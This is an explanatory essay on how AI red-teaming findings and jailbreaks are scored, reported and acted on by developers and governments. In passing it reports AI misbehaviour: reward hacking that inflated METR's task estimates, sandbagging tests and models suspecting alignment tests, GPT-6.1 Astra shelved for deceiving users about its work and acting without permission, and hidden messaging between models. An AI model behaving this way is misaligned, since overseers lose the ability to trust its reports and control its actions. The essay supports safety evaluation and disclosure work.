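The lack of a shared scale became a practical problem in June 2026. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, meaning they had found a way past its safeguards. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access. When Anthropic restored access, it published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, partly so that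 companies and governments could describe such jailbreaks in the same terms.

The scale runs from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical", and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort a working attack takes, and how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

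A severity rating needs a date, because it depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. The same behaviour today would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

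The draft also gives a technique a score of zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so a researcher's discretion can lower the severity rating of her own finding. This makes sense as a measure of present danger. But if a company made repairs in order of severity, it might fix the flaw she reported later than a similar one that somebody had posted online.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) welcome Anthropic's scale. Their main objection is that developers grade reports about their own products, often by unpublished criteria, and have reason to play them down. A minimum level does not solve this, because a company could still score a jailbreak too low. They propose published criteria and, ideally, an appeal to an independent expert.

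### Why a count is not a rate

The librarian's 24% is a failure rate because she fixed the question and the number of runs in advance and counted every answer. Red teamers rarely work this way. They change their prompts after each reply, pursue whatever looks promising, and stop when they succeed or run out of time.

Suppose one tester reports eight harmful answers from a model after 10 hours, and another reports 20 from a rival model after 50 hours:

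8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 an hour, and 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 an hour.

The model with fewer reported failures in total had twice as many per hour of testing. Even the hourly rates may reflect the testers' skill more than the models themselves, and neither the totals nor the rates measure how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

To measure a failure rate, a tester has to define a group of prompts, sample it without favouring those likely to cause failures, and record the good answers as well as the bad. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often the problem appears for "relevant prompts". The choice of relevant prompts can greatly change the rate. The librarian could count every question visitors ask about leaflets, or only questions about dates with an exception. The second group would probably give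 a much higher rate for the same model.

Volunteers can turn observations into reported findings with some support. At DEF CON in 2024, red teamers received a description of the model's purpose and the test's scope, and prepared statistically valid reports on a dedicated platform. An independent panel settled disputes.

### What it means to find nothing

When testers find no failures, their evidence supports a claim only about the search they carried out. For example, they could report that "two chemists with black-box access spent 40 hours on 12 scenarios and obtained no dangerous advice," but "the model gives no dangerous chemistry advice" would be too broad.

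Giving a model more tokens to work with may change the result. When UK AISI tested models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, it raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends describing such a score as performance within a particular budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

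The playbook also recommends considering the expected cost of each success. If an attack costs $5 to attempt and works 2% of the time, the average cost is:

$5 ÷ 0.02 = $250.

A tester who made only 20 attempts would have a 67% chance of seeing no success at all. Yet many criminals could afford $250.

### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI divides the claims that tests can support into capability, safeguard and comparison claims. A capability claim is about what a model can do when testers draw out its best performance. A safeguard claim is about how well a model's protections withstand a particular kind of attack. A comparison claim is about how different models perform under the same conditions.

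A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. The right harness depends on the claim. To support a capability claim, testers should use the best harness a capable user could reasonably assemble. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even if this understates what some models can do. When METR added tasks to one of its tests and changed the software it ran on, it retested models under the new setup so their scores remained comparable.

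A claim about a safeguard should be tested with attacks as strong as the relevant adversary could make. UK AISI's experts built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5 and found one technique that got the model to produce forbidden cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Testing with simple prompts might have missed it and would have supported only a claim about simple attacks. But a test with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

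### Errors that distort results

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a chemist asks 100 questions, and the model answers 30 correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and refuses 40. Its score could be:

30 ÷ 100 = 30%, if refusals count as failures;

30 ÷ 60 = 50%, if they don't count at all;

70 ÷ 100 = 70%, if they count as successes.

OpenAI used the third method in some tests of GPT-6 Astra to get a cautious upper estimate of its abilities. A report should include the number of refusals and how the testers counted them.

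Broken tasks include questions with missing files, unclear wording or a wrong answer key. If the back of the leaflet listed the museum as open every day in December, the model would have been right and the librarian's finding false.

Contamination means that the test questions or answers were in the model's training data, or that the model can look them up during the test. SecureBio tries to prevent this by keeping some questions private.

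METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take humans. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes were reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

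Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest of these errors to rule out. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests that it wasn't holding back. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. This makes the high scores weaker evidence that the model wouldn't sandbag when it doesn't suspect a test.

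The playbook covers evaluations more fully than open-ended red teaming, and it leaves open how to test a model's tendency to misbehave. OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline capability test through Codex, its coding tool. This brings the test closer to what customers use but lets OpenAI influence how outsiders test its models. Evaluators can limit that influence by also running their own harness and publishing both results.

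### Reporting to one company

Invited testers can use the form or tool the developer provides, but uninvited ones first have to find out where to send a report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security agencies and public databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Google's security programme recognised four kinds of prompt attack but accepted reports of only three, and it directed complaints about content elsewhere.

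Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a technique that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much better. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and researchers may tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But its programme for chemical and biological weapons still requires researchers to be accepted and to agree to confidentiality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that pressure over Fable 5, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in better channels but also direct experience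 of the current ones.

### One report for many companies

A private report usually reaches only one developer, although models with similar designs or training data often share flaws. There is little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher might need a day or more to complete the forms for a dozen organisations. According to Stanford HAI, researchers now commonly email the developer and hear nothing more, or post the flaw on social media.

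In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a standard AI Flaw Report and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The report would cover the system, the times, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates, with tags to help set priorities. The centre would send it to everyone affected, including data suppliers, developers and the sites that host models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests letting organisations subscribe to reports. Meta could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", for example, while a government agency could follow reports about cybersecurity.

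FLARE-AI, released on 1 July 2026, is a working version of the form. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The librarian would answer no to all three, and FLARE-AI would classify her report as a hazard, meaning conditions that may lead to harm. If a visitor had already made a wasted journey, it would be an incident. If a user answers yes to the third question, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

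A report has six required fields and can have up to 30 in total. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file, suggests who should receive it, and lets the user choose. By default it keeps no copy, which avoids a central store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

The coordination centre exists only in part. At the July launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, although the form could already produce a longer list of suggested recipients. One destination for reports is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the center's specialists will review incoming reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a public identification number.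 This suits security flaws well, but a software security centre is a less obvious place to judge bad medical advice or a misread leaflet. It is too early to know whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

GOLD EAGLE, a US government clearinghouse launched in July 2026, has a different purpose. It collects AI-generated reports of software flaws and, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), sends selected reports to the same CERT platform.

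### What system cards say about outside testers

Findings reach the public mainly through testers' papers and developers' system cards. Testers decide what to include in their papers, subject to any contract, while developers decide what goes in the system cards. Ahmad and colleagues say a developer might disclose which versions outsiders tested and when, the subjects they covered, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions.

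Public information about outside testing varies considerably between models released in 2026:

| Model and month | Outside testers | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research | UK AISI had three working days and CAISI a week; Apollo gave no formal assessment |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | METR, Center for AI Safety | METR's results were "consistent" with Anthropic's on automated AI research; the Center contributed to a virology test |
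| Claude Opus 5, July | UK AISI | It tested the model on cyber ranges, alongside five evaluations reported by Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | METR | Its results were again "consistent" with Anthropic's on automated AI research |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Jailbreak testers | OpenAI cites "internal and external" tests as evidence of stronger safeguards |

Anthropic usually names the organisations, so readers can look for their separate reports. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that the company added the Center for AI Safety's contribution two days after publication. But "consistent", the word Anthropic used in June and repeated in September, could describe either a demanding test that reached the same conclusion or a small one that could not have detected a difference. To tell which, readers need to know the number of tasks and how much time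 and access the testers had.

OpenAI says its own offline tests and a programme of internal and external testing show that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not say what the outside testers contributed. OpenAI gives more useful figures for a simulation it ran itself. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model's card reports that Astra never tried to get around a safety review in more than 54,000 coding tasks, compared with 5% for Sol. Equivalent figures for outside testers would include how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

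Disagreements are harder to find. The closest case in the table is Apollo's decision not to assess Opus 4.6, which was due to a lack of time rather than a dispute about results. Anthropic does disclose some of its own doubts. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Readers would benefit from knowing whether any outside expert disagreed with such a close judgment.

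A list of testers also doesn't show who was left out. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 but was not included in pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1. A card could name any regular tester that did not take part and give the reason.

### How reviewers rate the developers

Published reviews make it easier to compare Google's record with those of other companies. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a C+ for risk assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that this grade stands for "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grades cover much more than system cards, so the three companies with a C+ may still disclose different things about outsiders.

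Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at transparency and whether readers could verify the contents. A review of documents can reveal a missing date or an unexplained score, but not a finding that the developer left out.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing severe risks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice found on every criterion would have scored 54%.

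Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is one of the main purposes of open-ended red teaming. The review measured written commitments, and a company may do more than it commits to. But without a commitment, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether the red teaming described in a system card was enough.

### What to publish and what to withhold

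The librarian could publish her whole report without endangering anyone. In a report about a model that helped design a nerve agent, the danger lies mainly in the prompt, the answer and the technique. A developer could withhold those and still publish the model version, the date, the number of attempts and successes, the severity and whether the safeguards were on. Some of these details might also help an attacker, since knowing that a weakness was easy to find encourages others to look for it. The developer could withhold those details until it has repaired the flaw.

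Withholding the prompt and answer has drawbacks even when it is justified. Readers can't judge whether the answer was dangerous, as they could with the o3-mini answer about firearms, and other developers can't try the same prompt on their own models. Readers also can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

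It proposes that the public receive a summary or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, see the full version. The regulator's copy matters most, because the board and executives belong to the company being examined. The public version should at least describe what is missing, as METR did after Anthropic's redactions. A note such as "We removed six prompts and answers about nerve agents, all rated high" would give readers a sense of the problem without helping anyone repeat it.

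## What developers do with findings before release

When a report arrives, the developer's staff decide which policy covers it, how urgent it is and how to fix the fault. They then test the fix and judge whether the model is fit to release. A mistake at any of these steps can let a real fault go unfixed, even if the company intends to fix it.

### From report to repair

Suppose a pharmacist asks an unreleased model 200 questions about combining common medicines. In 30 of its answers (15%), the model approves a combination that could cause dangerous bleeding. She sends the developer all 200 conversations three weeks before launch.

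Staff first look for a policy that covers the answers, a step that Ahmad and colleagues describe as a key challenge after a campaign. Many content policies list things a model should refuse, but a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together should get an answer. If staff file the report under medical advice, they may train the model to refuse the question, which would stop the useful answers along with the dangerous ones. A new rule about what a good answer must mention would be better, but someone has to write it, and nobody may be responsible for a report that fits no existing category.

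Developers then decide which findings are most urgent. OpenAI told the G7 in 2025 that it prioritises actions by "impact, feasibility, and alignment with risk thresholds". A company has to consider feasibility, but doing so can rank a serious fault that needs retraining below a minor one that a filter would catch.

OpenAI usually fixes problems by refining the model's instructions, retraining the model, or adding safeguards to the product. New instructions are quick to write, but the model may not follow them. Retraining can change the underlying behaviour, but it takes longer and may disrupt other behaviour. Developers can add a filter late, but to help here it would have to recognise a dangerous pair of drugs, which is about as hard as answering the question properly. Filters also protect only people who use the developer's own service, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can run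 it without them.

Suppose the developer retrains the model and tests it again:

| Test | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist's 200 questions: dangerous answers | 30 (15%) | 0 |
| 200 new questions from a second pharmacist: dangerous answers | 28 (14%) | 12 (6%) |
| 200 questions about safe combinations: refusals | 4 (2%) | 22 (11%) |

A developer that reran only the original questions would think the fault was gone. The new questions show that the model learned the original cases better than the principle behind them. The repair also means that more patients with a harmless question get no answer, as the last row shows.

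The pharmacist's questions can then become an automated test, which the developer runs on every later version. This is the easiest way to stop an old fault from returning, but the test covers only what somebody has already found, and it becomes less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's recent models scored so close to perfect on its standard test of forbidden content that the scores were no longer informative. One of the new models, gpt-oss-120b, got a perfect score on that test's requests about non-violent illegal activity. In the matching category of a newer test, built from longer and more realistic conversations, it scored 0.692, which means the automated grader judged about 31% of its answers unsafe. OpenAI made the newer test hard on purpose, so ordinary users would not see failures at that rate, but the older test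 alone would have missed the weakness.

Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. OpenAI told the G7 that a model with "High" capability in a tracked area of severe risk needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before further development. The tracked areas are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so they don't cover bad advice about medicines. OpenAI classes other risks as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. Unacceptable risks call for redesign, escalation or avoidance. OpenAI did not publish the boundaries between these categories, so the pharmacist can't tell which one her 6% falls into.

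### GPT-4o and the user's own voice

The best-known finding from OpenAI's external red teaming is that GPT-4o occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI describes these instances as rare and unintentional. A convincing copy of someone's voice could help a fraudster, and a customer who had chosen one of the product's standard voices would be startled to hear their own.

OpenAI made two fixes. It trained the model on examples spoken in approved voices created with voice actors. It also built a classifier that listens while the model is speaking and ends the conversation if the voice doesn't match the chosen one. The training did not eliminate the problem, and OpenAI still listed unintentional imitation as a weakness when it published the system card in August 2024. The product therefore depended on the classifier to stop the imitation when it occurred.

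In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voice. About 4% of its alarms in English conversations were false, and about 5% in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that it might be disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary. If imitation was much rarer in real use than in OpenAI's test set, a larger share of the disconnections would have been false alarms.

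For a related problem, OpenAI wanted the model to refuse to identify a private person by voice but still recognise a famous quotation, and it measured both. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the deployed one, and correct answers rose from 70% to 83%. The deployed model still failed to properly answer about one legitimate request in six.

Because the red teamers had many different accents, OpenAI also used their recordings to build tests of whether the model worked equally well for different speakers. OpenAI could build these tests without any tester reporting unequal treatment.

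### Gaps in DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

OpenAI strengthened DALL-E 2's defences against sexually explicit images after outside testers got past them. It kept changing its safeguards during the limited preview, and in a May 2022 update it reported better text filters and credited lessons from the preview's users. The red team therefore prompted one of the fixes, but not all of that spring's improvements.

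Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed weaknesses involving sexual images and self-harm, as well as the misleading pictures described earlier. OpenAI built automated tests from the red teamers' prompts, but these covered only selected subjects. A fault in any other subject could return in the next version without the tests detecting it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* also lists safeguards outside the image model, including refusals by ChatGPT, which wrote the image requests, and classifiers that checked users' prompts. It is hard to match individual safeguards to individual red teamers' reports.

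A finding can also lead to further research, though the research does not itself change the released model. Red teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text, and OpenAI responded by testing whether one copy of a model could compress or encrypt a message that another could read. Two models that can exchange hidden messages are harder to supervise.

### The gpt-oss review

The most detailed public record of a developer responding to outside reviewers comes from the methodology review of gpt-oss, the downloadable models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A company can't recall downloaded copies or add filters to them, so before release OpenAI tried to estimate the worst an attacker could do. It trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with harmful requests. It then gave one version extra biological training and web browsing, and trained another on hacking exercises.

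OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, to criticise the method. They saw a draft paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from the same procedure on an older model, and they questioned the researchers for an hour.

OpenAI also limited what reviewers could recommend. According to METR (2025), a recommendation was in scope if it would improve the tests, concerned catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also included safeguards. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and the process gave reviewers no place to object to the release.

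The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It accepted nine of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent:

9 ÷ 12 = 75% of the urgent recommendations, and 2 ÷ 10 = 20% of the rest.

Among other changes, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in laboratory protocols, created a new test of that skill with uncontaminated questions, replaced an outdated virology test and tried a stronger harness. It also explained why it had rejected three urgent recommendations.

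One suggestion was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had already done this for some tests and expected little benefit from doing it for all of them. Another was to estimate what someone could achieve by using an open model wherever closed models refuse to help. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used for testing, so the estimate would give little information. That is a fair description of the tasks, but it means OpenAI lacked a good test for the danger of attackers combining models this way, which might be practical for them.

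The third concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which models have to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop it from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same signal. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Gpt-oss-120b also fell short of the human experts on ProtocolQA, and without that result the case for rating the model below "High" would have been weaker.

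METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. METR wanted an accurate measurement whatever the result, and good outside advice of this kind can make a model look safer.

### Where METR and OpenAI disagree

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight in its table. The difference seems to come from METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI listed this as done because it had clarified the criteria. METR called it only partly addressed because OpenAI had published neither the criteria nor a justification for them. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them.

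The two accounts also differ in smaller ways. OpenAI reported adding graphs for both biology and hacking that show how performance rises with more attempts, while METR found such a graph for one test. The counts of urgent recommendations don't quite match either. OpenAI counted 12, and METR marked six of its own as urgent. That leaves six for the other reviewers, who made only five of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI may have merged overlapping items. None of this suggests bad faith, but it shows why the person who reported a problem should help decide whether the developer has solved it.

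METR's statement needed OpenAI's approval. The one substantive change OpenAI requested was to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the paper, because it considers drafts confidential. METR says its conclusions stayed the same. But readers would need a comparison of the two versions to see what the reviewers had changed.

### Did the findings change the releases?

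A release includes the model, its safeguards, its launch date and the people who can use it. To say that an outsider's finding changed a release, three things must hold:

1. The finding was new to the developer, or at least gave it evidence it lacked.
2. It arrived while the developer could still act on it.
3. The developer would not have made the same change anyway.

The last condition is the hardest to verify, because companies rarely publish what they had planned to do. A plan dated before the test would be good evidence, as would a fix that matches the tester's report in unusual detail.

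| Case | New? | In time? | Unlikely without the finding? | Did it change the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2, gap in the defences | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| DALL-E 2, limited first release | Unclear | Yes | Doubtful | Perhaps slightly |
| DALL-E 3, several gaps | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Possibly; it did change the tests |
| GPT-4o, voice imitation | Partly | Yes | Only for the classifier, if at all | Possibly |
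| gpt-oss, outside review | Yes, in part | Yes | Probably, for the new tests | No sign of it; it changed the evidence |

The gap in DALL-E 2's defences is the strongest example of outside testers changing a model before release. They got past the existing defences, and OpenAI strengthened them before deployment. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's own staff were about to find the same gap, though they might have. The testers' advice to limit the first release is a weaker example, because OpenAI would probably have been cautious with DALL-E 2 anyway. It had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and put GPT-3 behind a waiting list in 2020.

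Although the voice case is well known, it is hard to tell how much the finding affected the release. OpenAI already knew from Voice Engine, its earlier speech generator, that synthetic voices could help impersonators. It seems to have learned from testing that GPT-4o could imitate a user's voice without being asked. OpenAI would probably have limited the product to a fixed set of voices anyway. The finding may have had more influence on the classifier, although OpenAI could also have built that to stop deliberate misuse.

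OpenAI planned to give the same voice feature to a small group of subscribers in late June 2024 but postponed it by a month. According to The Star's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety issues* (2024), the company said it was improving the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content", along with the user experience and its infrastructure. OpenAI didn't mention outside testers or voice imitation, and the delay could have been due mostly to infrastructure work, so it isn't clear evidence that the company was acting on red-teaming findings.

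For gpt-oss, the reviewers improved the evidence behind OpenAI's decision to release the model, which was the outcome OpenAI had hoped for. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the results contributed to the decision to release. A review can be worthwhile without changing the outcome, since OpenAI might have reached the opposite conclusion if the improved tests had gone badly. The model card does not separate the recommendations of METR, SecureBio and Kang, so they share the credit, and readers cannot tell what Kang, the only university researcher among them, contributed.

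### The model OpenAI shelved by itself

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

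This case meets all three conditions more clearly than any of the outside cases. Tests before launch showed a decline from the previous model, and OpenAI gave the results as its reason for cancelling. OpenAI may have lost less by cancelling than it seems, because it already expected more capable models to follow, but it still gave up a finished product that it had meant to sell within weeks.

OpenAI had also slowed its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, because of internal tests. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments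 on hold.

OpenAI gives outsiders some credit for the repairs to GPT-6 Astra, referring to "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". This implies that someone fixed what the testers found. But OpenAI does not describe any specific fault and how it was repaired, so the three conditions cannot be applied.

Staff have more influence than outside testers because they see a model earlier, can repeat a worrying test the same afternoon, and work with the people who set the launch date. An outside tester with a week's access sends in a report and waits. But Feffer and colleagues suggested that, because of conflicts of interest, employees might never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders might recommend it but could not enforce it. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that employees sometimes do recommend blocking a release, though outsiders still cannot enforce such a recommendation.

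### Reports that got little response

In 2024 Feffer and colleagues found that developers' public responses to papers on red teaming and jailbreaks had been "muted and generally mixed". Some researchers had told OpenAI and Anthropic about weaknesses in their models, but the weaknesses mostly persisted. Feffer and colleagues also examined six red-teaming exercises. Testers found problems in all six, but none led to a decision not to release the model. For public models, developers often gave no details of their repairs, so readers couldn't judge whether the repairs had worked.

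They found one notable exception, in which researchers led by Nasr got ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and changed its terms of use to forbid it, but only after the paper came out, 90 days after the researchers first reported the problem. The new terms mainly affect honest researchers, since a contract is unlikely to deter someone trying to steal training data.

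This evidence has two limits. Companies sometimes fix a fault without announcing it, so developers may have acted on more findings than the public record shows. The six exercises also came from published reports and news stories, which usually cover released models. This weakens the finding that no exercise stopped a release, because an exercise that led a developer to quietly abandon a model would probably never have entered the sample.

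Three later cases suggest that developers respond best to people they have asked, though the cases are too few to establish a pattern and involve different companies and kinds of report. OpenAI published an answer to the gpt-oss reviewers within weeks and gave reasons for the urgent items it turned down. The Spanish team was also invited to test o3-mini, but the system card doesn't mention the 87 unsafe answers the team found. xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's uninvited warning about a chemical weapon. The cases do show that a full answer is possible, and that a serious subject doesn't guarantee one.

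Feffer and colleagues propose that every exercise should establish who is responsible for fixes, how the developer will check that they work, and who holds the developer accountable. A developer could meet most of this proposal by publishing a list that gives each finding a date, a decision, a reason and the retest result, leaving out dangerous details. OpenAI's appendix on gpt-oss comes close to this. With such a list, the pharmacist could see that the developer had reduced her 15% to 6% and chosen to launch, and she could dispute that choice.

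### Who can make a developer act

Testers can seldom force a developer to fix a problem. Large developers' policies for managing severe risks, known as safety frameworks, give them wide discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The frameworks often leave unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive risk officer, and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

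Several companies also judge a model's risk by comparison with their competitors' models. Besides testing gpt-oss against its own thresholds, OpenAI similarly asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It first compared gpt-oss-120b with a DeepSeek model, then added two more Chinese models that came out during the work, and concluded that the release would add little. The argument is reasonable for one release, because an attacker gains nothing from a second model no better than the first. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, standards can fall across the industry without any company appearing to lower its own.

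California's SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish one of these frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law also leaves companies less exposed to fines if they promise less in their frameworks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They made this agreement under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported these dates on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and added that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are settled. An auditor could usefully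 check whether a company answers the reports it receives. But because the commitments are voluntary, the auditor would still depend on the company to act on any report it had ignored.

Congress is considering stronger measures, but none has become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

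Governments can sometimes act without new laws of this kind. The European Commission can already order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Outside researchers' jailbreaks led the Commerce Department to restrict Claude Fable 5, and that restriction had a far larger effect than any of the findings graded above. But it came after release and required a danger serious enough to alarm a government.

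The pharmacist's report of a 6% error rate on medicines would probably not alarm a regulator, and few regulators would block a model over it. That power suits faults that could help someone build a weapon. For faults like the one she found, a smaller duty on developers would do more good. The developer would have to reply by a fixed date, say what it had decided and why, and let her test the repair.
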